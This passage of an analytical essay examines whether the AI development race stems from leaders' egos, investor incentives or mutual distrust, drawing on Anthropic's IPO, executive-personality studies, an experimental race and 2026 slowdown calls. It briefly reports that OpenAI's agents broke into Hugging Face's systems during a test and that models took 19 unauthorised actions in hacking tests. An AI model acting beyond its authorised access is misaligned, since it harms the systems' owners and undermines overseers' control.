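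Anthropic's founders have been more willing to give up money than control. Each owns about 240 million shares, worth around $20 billion at the offer price, and has pledged to give away 80 percent of their stake. That would leave each with about $4 billion, while the special share preserves their joint majority of votes. Someone who mainly wanted wealth would not make that trade. A founder who likes power might, but so might one who sincerely fears what investors would do with the company, so the trade doesn't show which motive the founders have. When Musk asked for a majority of OpenAI in 2017, his colleagues took it as a sign that he wanted to rule alone. The main difference at Anthropic is that seven people have to share the votes.

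Anthropic also tells investors about conflicts between its mission and their returns. It must balance shareholders' financial interests against its public purpose and the interests of people its conduct affects. *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) describes the clearest case so far. The company refused to give the US government permission to use its models for every lawful purpose, which would have included mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. In February 2026 President Trump said he had ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, and the Pentagon labelled the company a risk to national security. Anthropic warns that the dispute could badly hurt its reputation and lead customers to delay purchases, however the courts rule.

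This shows that Anthropic will sometimes give up revenue on principle, but it did so while it was still private and investors were eager to buy in. Its investors accepted the lost revenue, but the dispute was over how people use the models, so Anthropic could refuse the Pentagon with little effect on its place in the race to train the next one.

Another risk factor concerns the hazard externality. Anthropic says the harm from an AI catastrophe could be so large that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover it. A shareholder who paid $83 can lose at most $83, and people who own no shares would bear nearly all of the remaining harm. An investor could therefore believe the warning about extinction and still buy the shares.

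CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026) describes Anthropic's listing as the largest in history. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) had suggested that some investors might pay less because Anthropic is a public benefit corporation. The shares opened at $111.50, a third above the offer price, but fell to $88.91 by the end of the next day.

Eleven days after the listing, Amodei disclosed that Anthropic had delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, mostly to protect the model from theft and to improve its alignment. He called this "very substantial" in a race where American labs are rarely more than a few months apart (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). The founders' votes meant no shareholder could stop him. A delay would be a harder test if it made Anthropic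 fall behind the leading labs while it still had rent to pay. It's also unclear who would make the decision then. Kevin Frazier, a law professor who spoke to Stokel-Walker, has seen no explicit rule that the board must decide whether to release a dangerous model, and he calls the choice of trustees "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals."

### Founders whom investors can't remove

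If shareholders' votes were the main cause of the race, companies whose founders can outvote the other shareholders should be slower. Mark Zuckerberg has about 61 percent of the votes at Meta but owns a much smaller share of it. At SpaceX, which now owns Musk's AI business, Musk had about 79 percent of the votes, according to filings from the years before its listing. Larry Page and Sergey Brin together still have just over half of the votes at Alphabet.

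None of these companies seems to have held back on spending. Meta's capital spending was about $72 billion in 2025, and in January 2026 the company forecast $115 billion to $135 billion for the year, mostly because of AI. On the podcast Access in September 2025, Zuckerberg accepted that Meta might end up "misspending a couple of hundred billion dollars", but he thought there was a greater risk that superintelligence would arrive sooner than Meta had planned for, leaving it badly placed for what he considered the most important technology in history.

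Meta's shareholders have sometimes pushed the company to spend less. In October 2022 Brad Gerstner, whose fund owned Meta shares, published a letter asking Zuckerberg to cut staff and reduce capital spending by at least $5 billion a year. Meta's shares had fallen by more than half that year, and Zuckerberg soon laid off 11,000 people, so investors can influence even a founder they can't remove. Three years later the shares dropped 11 percent in a day after Meta announced higher spending, along with a large tax charge. Zuckerberg still raised spending again, though a founder with fewer votes might have had to slow down.

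Musk's companies have moved even faster. In 2024 xAI built a data centre with 100,000 AI chips in Memphis in 122 days, and by mid-2025 it was using up about $1 billion a month, according to Bloomberg. Musk said he joined the race because he would rather take part than watch, a reason that has nothing to do with investors. He also wants more voting power at Tesla. In January 2024 he wrote that he would be uncomfortable making the company a leader in AI and robotics without about 25 percent of the votes, which he described as enough to be influential but not so much that shareholders couldn't overrule him.

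This is fairly strong evidence that shareholders' votes don't drive the race. It is weaker evidence against the structural explanation as a whole, because Zuckerberg's reasoning is mostly about the consequences of arriving late, which would worry many people in his position. Founders who control their companies still need money. SpaceX raised $75 billion when it went public in June at a valuation of $1.75 trillion. A company that pays its researchers partly in shares also has to care about its share price. Tangermann (2026) reports in *Anthropic Stock Sputters After Historic IPO* that investors are already wary of the debt behind the new data centres. If investors stopped lending, the race could slow even though the founders still had all their votes.

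The comparison is also weak because founders who keep control are mostly those who insisted on it, so they may want power more than others do. Their companies might race because of the founders' characters, even while other companies with less domineering leaders race because of their investors.

### Whether investors push leaders or leaders recruit investors

In the spring of 2019, an interviewer asked Altman how OpenAI would make money. He said he had no idea, but that OpenAI had made a "soft promise" to investors that it would build a generally intelligent system and then ask it how to earn them a return. The audience laughed, and he said he really believed it. Merchant, who retells the exchange, argues that OpenAI used the idea of AGI to attract money, staff and customers before it had a business. The leaders were clearly recruiting the investors then, since nobody could have demanded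 growth from a company with no revenue and no plan for any.

But Merchant also explains why investors were looking for someone like Altman. Interest rates were very low in the 2010s, and technology investors got used to backing grand plans that lost money. Then rates rose and several fashionable technologies failed, so investors badly needed a new success when ChatGPT arrived. On this account, Altman's story attracted so much money because of conditions he hadn't created, and another founder with a similar story might have attracted it too.

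The terms investors accept suggest that the most sought-after founders have more bargaining power than investors. Lichtenberg cites figures from the finance professor Jay Ritter showing that 15 of the 31 technology companies that listed in the United States in 2025 had more than one class of shares, which usually gives founders most of the votes. Since 1980, technology companies that listed this way have outperformed comparable shares by about 19 percentage points over three years, while those with a single class have trailed slightly. These returns explain why investors keep giving up their votes, but they don't prove that founder control improves results, because founders with the most promising companies can demand the most control.

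Once founders take investors' money, it influences them in turn. A leader who raised money for computing by promising rapid progress now has contracts that only rapid progress can cover. Altman wanted AGI in 2015 without investors' prompting, but by 2026 changing his mind would have been very expensive.

Investors may also choose confident founders without meaning to. Suppose a cautious founder has an even chance of returning three times an investor's money, and a bold one has a 2 percent chance of returning 100 times. On average, the cautious founder returns 1.5 times the investment and the bold one returns twice the investment. An investor who can spread money over many companies will prefer the bold founders, though nearly all of them will fail. A founder has only one company, so one who accepts those odds must either overrate them or want something besides money. The founders with the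 most funding will then be unusually confident or unusually driven, even if no investor likes those traits.

Anthropic raised a record sum while warning of human extinction, so investors seem willing to tolerate pessimism about safety from people who are optimistic about growth. They sometimes tolerate slowness too. Ilya Sutskever left OpenAI in 2024 and co-founded Safe Superintelligence, which promised to protect its work from short-term commercial pressure. By April 2025 investors had given it about $3 billion without seeing a product. That would cover less than three months of Anthropic's reported bill from SpaceX, but it shows that a founder with Sutskever's reputation could raise money from patient investors.

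## What studies of executives, scientists and experimental races show

Investors decide which founders to fund, and founders with a good story can pick their investors, so it's impossible to tell from the AI companies alone what a different leader would have done. Researchers have made cleaner comparisons elsewhere. Some have followed managers from one company to the next to find out how much changes with the person. Others have compared similar people in different positions, by putting strangers into a small experimental AI race or by comparing scientists who compete for credit with scientists who mostly don't. Managers do seem to influence their companies, but ordinary people who show no sign of unusual egos also hurry when they have a rival.

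### Managers who change companies

If a company's decisions depended only on its circumstances, it wouldn't matter who ran it. Bertrand and Schoar (2003), in *Managing with Style*, tested this by following slightly more than 500 top managers through about 600 large American companies between 1969 and 1999. Each manager had worked for at least two of the companies, and had stayed at each for three years or more. For a policy $y$, such as research spending, at company $i$ in year $t$, their model was essentially

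$$y_{it} = \alpha_t + \gamma_i + \beta X_{it} + \lambda_m + \varepsilon_{it}$$

Here $\alpha_t$ stands for whatever affected every company that year, $\gamma_i$ for whatever stayed the same about the company, and $X_{it}$ for its changing size and finances. The term $\lambda_m$ is the manager's own effect, and $\varepsilon_{it}$ is the part that the other terms don't explain.

Adding managers to the model raised the share of variation it explained by a little over four percentage points on average, after correcting for the extra variables. The gain was about 11 points for acquisitions and about 5 for both research and capital spending, though the company, the year and the finances already explained 91 percent of the variation in capital spending.

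A few points can still mean large differences between individuals. The companies averaged about 0.7 acquisitions a year. A manager at the 75th percentile raised that by 0.44, and one at the 25th percentile lowered it by 0.49. Managers at those two percentiles would also differ in capital spending by about two thirds of the average level.

The pace of an AI lab depends mainly on capital and research spending, and managers accounted for less additional variation in these than in acquisitions. This seems to favour the structural explanation. However, the method can't isolate the influence of a founder who never leaves. Zuckerberg's influence on Meta would be part of $\gamma_i$, along with everything else that has stayed the same there, so the four-point average is probably of little use for judging companies whose founders still run them.

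Bertrand and Schoar also checked whether companies had changed course before the new manager came. They pretended that each manager had arrived three years early and looked for signs of the manager's style in those years. They found almost none, so the changes came with the manager. But they add that boards don't pick managers at random. A board that has already decided to expand may hire an aggressive manager to do it, and the expansion would still begin when the manager arrived.

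*Managers with and without Style* (Fee, Hadlock and Pierce, 2013) deals with this problem by looking at chief executives who left for reasons unconnected with the company's plans, such as death. Company policies changed no more than usual after these departures, but changed a great deal after departures that the board may have wanted. This is close to the ideal test of changing only the leader, and the result favours the structural explanation, though a board that was happy with its last chief executive will probably look for someone similar.

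A manager's style may come from earlier circumstances. In *The Effect of Managers on Systematic Risk*, Schoar, Yeung and Zuo (2020) also followed managers who moved between companies, and found that they differ in how much they expose a company to market-wide ups and downs. Whether a manager's first job began in a recession explains part of the difference.

### How much of a leader's record is luck

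Studies that credit leaders with their companies' results have to allow for luck. Suppose that profits were entirely random from year to year and that every chief executive served five years. Some would have a good run and others a bad one. If single years vary with variance $\sigma^2$, five-year averages vary with variance

$$\frac{\sigma^2}{5}$$

Grouping the years by chief executive would therefore seem to explain about 20 percent of the variation in profits, even though no chief executive had affected profits.

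Fitza (2014) argued in *The Use of Variance Decomposition in the Investigation of CEO Effects* that earlier researchers had mistaken much chance variation for the effect of leadership. Quigley and Graffin (2017) replied in *Reaffirming the CEO Effect Is Significant and Much Larger than Chance* that Fitza's method overstated the role of chance, and that with a better statistical model, the effect of chief executives was well above what chance would produce. Fitza answered that most of the measured effect was still due to chance.

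The dispute is less damaging to Bertrand and Schoar's findings about decisions. Luck affects a company's profits much more than it affects whether the company buys a competitor, and a lucky run at one employer shouldn't follow a manager to the next. But the dispute is a good reason not to infer character from success. If ChatGPT had flopped, the decisions that now make Altman look bold would probably look like poor judgment.

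### Narcissism and the need for an audience

The closest thing to a strong wish for status in research on executives is narcissism, which combines a grandiose but fragile view of oneself with a need for admiration. Chief executives rarely take personality tests for researchers, so in *It's all about me* (2007) Chatterjee and Hambrick used indirect signs to study 111 chief executives of computer hardware and software companies between 1992 and 2004. They recorded how prominently the chief executives were pictured in annual reports and featured in press releases, how often they used words like "I" and "me" in interviews, and how much more they earned than the next-best-paid executive at their company.

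Narcissism in leaders seems to have made their companies bolder. Those with more narcissistic leaders changed strategy more often and made more and bigger acquisitions. They had bigger wins and losses, but on average they performed no better or worse than the others.

A study of drug companies is closer to the AI race because it concerns a new technology that threatened established firms. *CEO Narcissism, Audience Engagement, and Organizational Adoption of Technological Discontinuities* (Gerstner, König and colleagues, 2013) examined how major pharmaceutical companies responded to biotechnology from 1980 to 2008. When the media took a strong interest in biotechnology, highly narcissistic chief executives were nearly three times as likely as the least narcissistic to make a bold move into it, such as buying a biotech company. Narcissistic chief executives were no bolder than others when the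 media weren't interested, according to *Narcissistic CEOs Take Bold Action When There's an Appreciative Audience* (2013), a Daily Stat item from Harvard Business Review.

This separates a wish for admiration from other motives that lead to the same action. A chief executive who believed in biotechnology would have invested in it whether or not reporters were watching. If AI leaders are similar, ego should have sped up the race most since the end of 2022, when ChatGPT gave them an enormous audience. It would explain less about 2015, when few people outside the field were paying attention.

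Chatterjee and Hambrick (2011), in *Executive Personality, Capability Cues, and Risk Taking*, predicted that narcissistic leaders would be fairly indifferent to objective measures of their performance but would become much bolder after praise in the media. Such a leader might ignore a poor safety record but speed up development after appearing on a magazine cover.

In a 2015 correction to their paper, Gerstner and colleagues explained that some of their regressions included redundant variables, and that removing these left the tests of their hypotheses unchanged. They had also cited the wrong method for dealing with a more serious possibility, that certain situations attract narcissists or bring out narcissism in people. For example, a company that expects upheaval may want a showman in charge. Researchers can adjust for the circumstances they have measured, but not for everything a board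 knows when it appoints a chief executive.

A more serious problem is that photographs and pay may not measure narcissism at all. A publicity department may choose the photograph, and a board may pay one executive far more than the rest because that person is hard to replace. OpenAI paid Altman about $76,000 in 2023, so relative pay would rank him among the least narcissistic executives in the industry. The evidence for using pronouns as a measure is even weaker. *Narcissism and the Use of Personal Pronouns Revisited* (Carey, Brucks and colleagues, 2015) combined samples totalling more than 4,800 people who had taken narcissism tests and found almost no relationship between their scores and how often they used "I".

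Researchers have since tried other signs of narcissism. Junge et al. (2024), in *Narcissism at the CEO–TMT Interface*, developed a measure based on executives' LinkedIn profiles, which people at least write about themselves. But a profile shows how someone wants to look to employers and customers, and a modest person may have good business reasons to boast there.

A large ego could also make a leader less likely to join a race. INSEAD Knowledge describes a study of how 300 large American companies between 1997 and 2006 imitated strategies that their directors had seen elsewhere. Narcissistic chief executives were less influenced by what other directors had seen, and some apparently did the opposite to show their superiority. They were more inclined to copy companies where they had worked themselves. Such a chief executive might refuse to chase a competitor's product, but would probably also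 ignore a board member who urged caution.

### Overconfidence and competition

Overconfidence is a little easier to measure than narcissism, because executives sometimes bet their own money. A chief executive's salary and reputation already depend on the company, so a prudent executive will usually cash in share options once they are worth a lot. An executive who holds on to them presumably expects the share price to keep rising.

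*CEO Overconfidence and Innovation* (Galasso and Simcoe, 2011) applied this measure to large American companies between 1980 and 1994. When an overconfident chief executive arrived, a company's patents, weighted by how often later patents cited them, increased by roughly 25 to 35 percent. The effect was larger in more competitive industries. *Are Overconfident CEOs Better Innovators?* (Hirshleifer, Low and Teoh, 2012) covered 1993 to 2003 and added a measure based on how the press described each executive. Companies with overconfident leaders invested more in innovation, won more patents and had more volatile share prices. However, these leaders produced more innovation only in industries that were already innovative.

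These findings cast doubt on the idea that strong pressure makes personality irrelevant. The museum-donation formula adds personality to pressure, but in these studies the setting seems to have increased personality's effect. Overconfidence went with more patents where competition was stronger, and narcissism went with bolder moves when the media were watching. Similarly, overconfidence in the simplest contest model sped up only the more crowded race.

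Executives who hold on to options aren't necessarily overconfident, since some will know something good about the company that outsiders don't. These studies also suggest that a confident leader would build more and try riskier projects, but they didn't measure whether such leaders skip safety tests or put other people at risk.

### An AI race between strangers

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) had ordinary people play a simplified version of the race. They recruited 471 people through Prolific, an online service that finds participants for research, and analysed the choices of 338. Each participant played a company developing a technology and competed against an anonymous stranger chosen at random. In each round, both players simultaneously chose either a safe move, which took them one step forward, or an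 unsafe move, which took them one and a half. The race lasted at least five rounds. After that, each round had a 20 percent chance of being the last, so players didn't know when it would end.

Unsafe moves also earned players more points immediately. If both players moved safely in a round, each earned 1 point, and if both moved unsafely, each earned 2. If only one player moved unsafely, that player earned 2.4 and the other 0.6. The player who was ahead at the end won a much larger prize of 100 points, worth £2, which the players split if they tied.

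The catch was that a winner could suffer a setback and lose everything earned in the race, and so could each player after a tie. The chance of a setback was

$$p_{\max} \times \frac{\text{unsafe moves}}{\text{all moves}}$$

The maximum, $p_{\max}$, was 10, 60 or 90 percent, depending on the group. A player who lost the race faced no such risk.

Before collecting the data, Fernández Domingos and Han registered two main predictions. They expected people to play more safely when the maximum risk was 90 percent than when it was 60 percent. They also expected people with a greater taste for risk, measured beforehand by which of six gambles they chose, to make more unsafe moves. The data supported neither prediction. The table shows the share of unsafe moves after the first round, and what two players would each earn on average if both stuck to one kind of move.

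| Maximum risk | Unsafe moves | Points each, both always safe | Points each, both always unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 64% | 59 | 61 |
| 60% | 56% | 59 | 27 |
| 90% | 56% | 59 | 7 |

Some unsafe play made sense at every level of risk, because a player can win by half a step against a rival who never moves unsafely by making a single unsafe move, at little risk. But people made far more unsafe moves than that. The 60 percent and 90 percent groups also behaved almost identically, even though a winner who had made the average share of unsafe moves had a 34 percent chance of losing everything in the first group and a 51 percent chance in the second.

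This result is a problem for a simple version of the structural explanation, in which people race because the rewards make it worthwhile. If that were right, raising the penalty by half should have slowed the players down. The result fits better with Grace's suggestion that people may race when it isn't in their interest. These players had no investors to please and no famous rival to beat.

People may have responded to the penalty at the bottom of the range, since they played less safely in the 10 percent group. The difference was modest, at about a third of a standard deviation, and only just statistically significant. Fernández Domingos and Han added that group after seeing the first results. About 69 percent of its members came from South Africa, compared with 23 percent in the 60 percent group, so the groups differed in more than the penalty. The effect of the penalty was no longer significant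 once the analysis controlled for nationality and other characteristics.

### What the players responded to

After their predictions failed, Fernández Domingos and Han looked for other patterns in the 2,888 choices that people made after the first round. The clearest was that people tended to move unsafely after their rival did. In one version of their statistical model, which has the same form as the museum-donation formula, a rival's unsafe move added 0.83 to the push towards an unsafe move, while a participant's own unsafe choice in the first round added 0.21. For someone otherwise evenly split, the first raises the chance of an unsafe move from 50 to 70 percent, and the second raises it to 55 percent.

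The first-round choice is the experiment's closest measure of disposition. Everyone made it before seeing what their rival would do, so people in the same group who chose differently must have differed beforehand. A single choice is a crude measure, and a better one would probably predict more. Measured taste for risk predicted nothing, but someone can dislike gambling and still hate to lose. The experiment didn't measure competitiveness, narcissism or confidence, so it can't show that ego was unimportant. Even the full model explained only a small part of the variation, so the rival and the first choice together leave most of what people did unexplained.

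The link between a player's moves and a rival's also depends on the method of analysis. Fernández Domingos and Han had preregistered a type of analysis that allows each pair its own tendency to play unsafely. In that type of analysis, the effect was about half as large as in the comparable version of the later model, and it narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. Some of the apparent retaliation may come from pairs in which both players were already inclined to play unsafely.

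Random matching could help settle this. A rival's first move can't be a response to the participant, so participants' reactions to it in the second round should show cause and effect fairly cleanly. In later rounds, each player is also reacting to the other's reactions. The main analysis combines all rounds after the first, and Fernández Domingos and Han say its results shouldn't be interpreted as causal.

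The evidence for the claim in the paper's title, that falling behind drives unsafe play, is weaker. After a round in which both players had moved safely, being one step further behind raised the odds of an unsafe move by about a third. This effect was barely significant, and it was not significant when the model left out first-round choices. After a round in which a participant had moved unsafely, being behind appeared to make another unsafe move slightly less likely. The experiment is therefore better evidence that people match a rival's moves than that they play unsafely because they have fallen behind.

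Fernández Domingos and Han also built a model of how strategies might spread through a population as people copy the successful ones. It has four strategies: always safe, always unsafe, and two that copy the rival's last move after starting either safely or unsafely. When the maximum risk is 90 percent, the strategy that starts safely and then copies does best. Against an unsafe rival, a player using it stays half a step behind for the rest of the race and is protected from any setback, which makes deliberately losing safer than winning.

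The experiment had no group that played without a rival, so it can't show how much of the unsafe play came from competition. Unsafe moves paid more in each round, and someone playing alone might also have chosen them for the money. But the experiment does show that a race can produce a lot of risky play without a feud like the one between Musk and Altman. The players had never met, couldn't talk to each other and had no reputation to gain.

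### Scientists who race for credit

The players in that experiment competed for £2. Scientists often compete for credit, which is the hardest prize to classify as either ego or an incentive. They have fought for centuries over who discovered something first. In *Priorities in Scientific Discovery* (1957), the sociologist Robert Merton wrote that he thought it was inadequate to explain these fights by saying that people are vain, or that science attracts vain people. Scientists who were otherwise modest still fought over priority. Their friends and followers often joined in with nothing to gain for themselves, because they felt that somebody had broken a moral rule.

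Merton concluded that scientists learn to care about being first from science itself. The institution exists to extend knowledge, so it values originality and rewards it mainly with recognition. Scientists give their findings away when they publish them, and the only property right they keep is being known as the discoverer. *The reward system of science* quotes Merton's description of "an elaborate system for allocating rewards" to people who live up to the norms of science. On this view, scientists may want credit more because of their training than because they are vain.

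Several leaders in the AI race had that training. Hassabis, Amodei and Sutskever all earned doctorates and published research before they ran companies. Musk, Altman and Zuckerberg didn't, so if they crave credit, the craving must come from something else. Merton's account explains why scientists in general want to be first, but not why some want it much more than others.

Hill and Stein (2025), in *Race to the Bottom*, measured how this competition affects the quality of the work. They studied structural biology, where researchers work out the three-dimensional shapes of proteins and deposit them in a public database that includes objective measures of each structure's precision. They estimated each protein's potential, meaning how many citations it was likely to attract, and compared proteins at the 90th percentile with those at the 10th. The high-potential proteins were about 60 percent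 more likely to be the subject of a race between teams. Researchers finished the structures of these proteins more than two months faster, and the quality was about 0.7 standard deviations lower.

Because important proteins might be harder to work on, Hill and Stein also looked at a second group of scientists, in federally funded projects to map a wide variety of proteins. These scientists published only about 20 percent of their structures in journals, compared with more than 80 percent for everyone else, so they had less reason to worry about being first. If promising proteins are harder, both groups should do worse on them, but quality fell much more steeply among the scientists who competed for publication. By this comparison, competition reduced quality by 0.4 standard deviations and shortened the work by more than four months, or about 20 percent.

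The two groups did work of similar quality on the least promising proteins, where there was little to race for, so it is unlikely that universities had just hired more careless people. Scientists who love to compete may avoid jobs on a mapping project, but their taste for competition seems to have affected their work only when there was a prize. This comparison comes closer than most to separating the effect of scientists' situation from that of their personalities, and it shows that their situation mattered a good deal.

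In a survey experiment, Hill and Stein then asked 309 structural biologists to imagine a project with promising early results, and told them at random that a competing team was either very unlikely or very likely. Those told a rival was unlikely said they would take 17 months to finish, and those told one was likely said 11. The second group also planned less checking, but only about 3 percent less on an index of six kinds of checks. They may have meant to work harder rather than more carelessly, or they may not have wanted to admit to cutting corners. In a larger survey of 8,237 researchers, people in every field planned to finish sooner when they expected a rival.

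### The real cost of coming second

Hurrying makes sense only if coming second does harm, and scientists appear to overestimate that harm. Hill and Stein (2025), in *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science*, used the same database to find 1,611 races in which separate teams had finished the same protein structure before either saw the other's work. The second papers to come out got 21 percent fewer citations. They were nearly 20 percent less likely to appear in one of the ten leading journals, but only 2.6 percent less likely to be published at all. The harm could also last, since the scientists who came second got about 20 percent fewer citations for their later work.

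In a survey of more than 800 structural biologists, however, respondents expected a paper that came second to get 59 percent fewer citations. They put the chance of a rival beating them between submission and publication at 27 percent. The actual figure was 3 percent, or 8 percent for projects most like the one in the survey. Some respondents may have counted looser kinds of overlap, which the database wouldn't detect, but that can't easily explain their error about citations.

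In the simplest contest model, effort is proportional to the gap between winning and losing. If the winner gets 100 citations, the real gap is 21 and the expected gap is 59. Two teams that believed in the larger gap would each put in

$$\frac{59}{21} \approx 2.8$$

times as much effort as the real reward justified. They would be responding sensibly to an incentive that is mostly imaginary.

Ego doesn't explain this mistake, because highly cited scientists and less cited ones expected similar losses, at 58 and 61 percent. The belief seems to be common to the field rather than specific to its most ambitious members. Incentives don't fully explain it either, since the reward is smaller than people believe. AI leaders could be making the same kind of mistake about the reward for being first. Structural biologists still misjudge the stakes after watching hundreds of races end, and nobody has yet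 seen a race to AGI end. But the first company to build AGI might also gain more than anyone expects.

Reputation mattered as well as speed. When a well-known lab beat a little-known one, it received 65 percent of the two papers' citations. When the little-known lab won, it received only 46 percent, less than the lab it had beaten. A famous AI lab might therefore lose less credit by coming second than its leaders fear.

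### From these studies to a handful of founders

Studies of executives describe average differences across hundreds of people, but only a few people lead the AI race, and they are unlikely to be typical. If nearly all of them are very confident, comparing them with one another will make confidence look irrelevant, even if less confident people would never have started the race. Most of the managers Bertrand and Schoar studied were professionals whom a board had hired and could dismiss. Several of the AI founders can outvote their shareholders, so a founder's character probably has more effect than a hired manager's.

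The uncertainty of the work may increase the effect further. In *Managerial Style and Attention*, Dessein and Santos theorize that managers have limited attention and tend to spend it on what they already know best. This makes little difference in a simple business, but in a complex one, small differences in expertise can lead to very different decisions because each manager concentrates on a different part of the problem. By this reasoning, a founder who understands computing power and one who understands safety research could take similar labs in different directions, even if their egos were the same. The theory hasn't been tested directly on AI companies.

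In the experimental race, setbacks hurt only the player who took the risk and won, so a player could avoid them by losing. A catastrophe caused by one AI lab could destroy the others, so coming second would offer no protection, which is why Dziuda expects labs to race. The players also could not talk to each other or stay out of the race, and they had very little money at stake. Their behaviour is therefore evidence about how fast people go once they are in a race, but not about who would choose to enter one.

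Structural biology has higher stakes for the people involved, and they chose to compete. But Hill and Stein calculate that later teams' better versions of the same structures eventually recovered about three quarters of the quality lost to racing, although redoing the work cost between $1.5 billion and $8.8 billion over about fifty years. Some mistakes in building AI, such as a careless product release, will be repairable in the same way, but the catastrophes that the labs' leaders warn about would not be.

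A few AI leaders have changed companies, as Bertrand and Schoar's managers did, but mostly from one racing lab to another. Amodei went from OpenAI to Anthropic, while Suleyman left DeepMind, started another AI company and then took charge of Microsoft's consumer AI business. If they behaved the same way at each company, the reason could be their character or the similar pressures they faced. Sutskever's move to Safe Superintelligence is more informative, since the commercial pressure there is supposed to be weaker. But he chose that company's terms himself, so if it proves slower and more careful, it will be hard to tell whether the terms changed his behaviour or he had already changed his mind.

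## What happened when lab leaders called for a slowdown

In 2026 the leaders of several frontier labs said publicly that they wanted AI to advance more slowly. Each explanation of the race predicts different behavior from them. If ego drives them, they will call for restraint when it makes them look responsible, but give up nothing important. If incentives drive them, they may mean what they say, but they will slow down only under a rule that binds all the labs. If they sincerely distrust one another, they will slow down once someone has checked that their rivals are being careful.

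| Situation | Ego | Incentives | Distrust of rivals |
|---|---|---|---|
| No common rule, and nobody checks rivals | Talk but no costly delay | Talk but no costly delay | Talk but no costly delay |
| Outsiders confirm that rivals are careful, but nothing limits speed | No change | No change | Labs slow down |
| An enforced rule limits every lab's speed | Labs that are behind resist it | Labs slow down | Labs slow down |

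The top row describes the labs' situation for nearly all of 2026, and all three explanations predict the same behaviour in that situation. A leader who warned about the race and kept racing could therefore have had any of these motives. A delay that hurts the lab making it is more informative, because the simple form of each explanation doesn't predict such a delay.

Each explanation can be stretched to fit a slowdown, though. Narcissistic drug company executives made their bold moves when the media were watching, and a leader who craves admiration might accept a real loss to be admired for restraint. Incentives can slow a single lab if the danger to that lab gets high enough, since even in Gan's model a racing lab considers its own share of the risk. A leader who distrusts rivals may feel able to pause when those rivals have just had a setback.

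### Musk and the 2023 letter

On 22 March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on risks from powerful technologies, published an open letter asking every lab to stop training models more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The letter called for a public, verifiable pause that included all the important labs, and for governments to impose one if the labs didn't agree quickly. Musk signed it. He had registered xAI on 9 March, and he announced the company in July, when the proposed pause would have had more than two months left.

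Musk's call for a pause at first looks like ego, or at least self-interest, because he was preparing to join the race himself. A pause on the most powerful models would not have held him back, since he had none, and it would have helped him catch up. If he was joining only because nobody else would stop, he could also have waited to find out whether they would.

But Musk may have guessed that the other labs wouldn't pause, and no major lab did. He had asked for a rule that applied to every lab, but none came, and if incentives drive the race, we wouldn't expect labs to hold back without one. He kept to the letter's terms, which covered only models more powerful than GPT-4. xAI's first model, released that November, was weaker than GPT-4 by the company's own account. His texts to Altman in the months before the letter also show real distrust of OpenAI.

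Amodei didn't want a slowdown in 2023. In his September 2026 essay, he writes that the idea "made little sense back then" because the models were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers of stronger ones. That may well be true, but Anthropic was also behind OpenAI in 2023, and by 2026 it was at or near the front. Limiting every lab's rate of progress tends to keep the labs in their current order, whereas banning the training of the most powerful models lets labs that are behind catch up. Musk and Amodei each supported the kind of slowdown that suited his company's position at the time.

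### The employees' statement and OpenAI's first pause

Anthropic began the 2026 discussion in June. Quartz reported that the company said the world should have the option to slow or temporarily pause AI development, because AI was already speeding up the work of building its own successors. Asking for that option is much easier than slowing down. Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder, compared the industry to a car with a gas pedal and no brake.

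During a test in July, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), the employees' petition mentioned earlier, appeared later that month. Its website lists 1,171 signers, including Amodei, the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, and Google DeepMind's chief strategy officer. The signers asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the "technical and governance tools" for deliberately pacing automated AI development.

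The statement didn't ask any company to slow down, and signing it committed nobody to anything, so it is poor evidence that the signers would make a sacrifice. It is slightly better evidence for the structural explanation, because the signers worked at competing labs and some of them help set the pace. However, blaming competition is convenient for insiders.

The statement may have mattered more as a signal between the labs. John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI who is now chief scientist at Thinking Machines, another AI company, said he signed partly to help establish common knowledge that the labs might need to coordinate. If a lab learns that its rivals' chief scientists also want a way to slow down, it has a little more reason to expect those rivals to use one. That matters because a lab's willingness to slow down depends partly on whether it expects its rivals to do the same. Schulman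 also wanted the labs to start designing mechanisms for slowing down without waiting for the government.

OpenAI acted first. Its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published on 18 August, cited the Hugging Face break-in and early evidence that its coming model, Astra, might reach the "critical" level of hacking ability in the company's safety rules. OpenAI had halted reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model learns by trial and error, for two weeks on the models it was preparing to release. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*, its largest planned run was still on hold, while smaller training jobs continued.

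Anthropic did not follow. A few days earlier, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026), Anthropic had said it wouldn't need to pause its most capable models if it kept to the safeguards in its own 186-page report. Axios called this a reversal of the usual roles, since Anthropic had the reputation for caution. The leaders' reputations were therefore a poor guide to how the companies behaved in August.

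Recent accidents predict how strongly each lab reacted better, but not perfectly. In Axios's *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026), an unnamed source said the Hugging Face incident had set off a broader change in how the labs thought about safety. OpenAI had caused that incident, so it makes sense that OpenAI reacted most. However, Axios also reports that the UK's AI Security Institute had recorded 19 unauthorised actions by the two companies' models during hacking tests, 17 involving Anthropic's models and two involving OpenAI's.

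It is hard to say how much the August pause set OpenAI back. Altman said that OpenAI still expected to release a new model soon and that the pause would affect later ones, according to *“急踩刹车”，OpenAI暂缓前沿模型训练两周* (Liu, 2026), an article in the Chinese business news outlet Yicai. Liu adds that investors were already unhappy. OpenAI's revenue had grown by 18 percent between the first and second quarters, to $6.7 billion, but its operating loss had grown to $12.3 billion. Anthropic's second-quarter revenue was more than $11.5 billion. That OpenAI paused under these conditions is some evidence that impatient investors did not control its pace.

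Liu describes sceptics online who suspected that "paused for safety" would become a standard excuse for training runs that had gone badly, and pointed out that nobody outside OpenAI could tell whether a pause was really for safety. A company with disappointing sales has more use for such an excuse than a successful company does. So the pause could show that safety overrode commercial pressure, or it could be a cover story prompted by that pressure, and the public evidence isn't enough to tell which.

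### Amodei's essay and the replies

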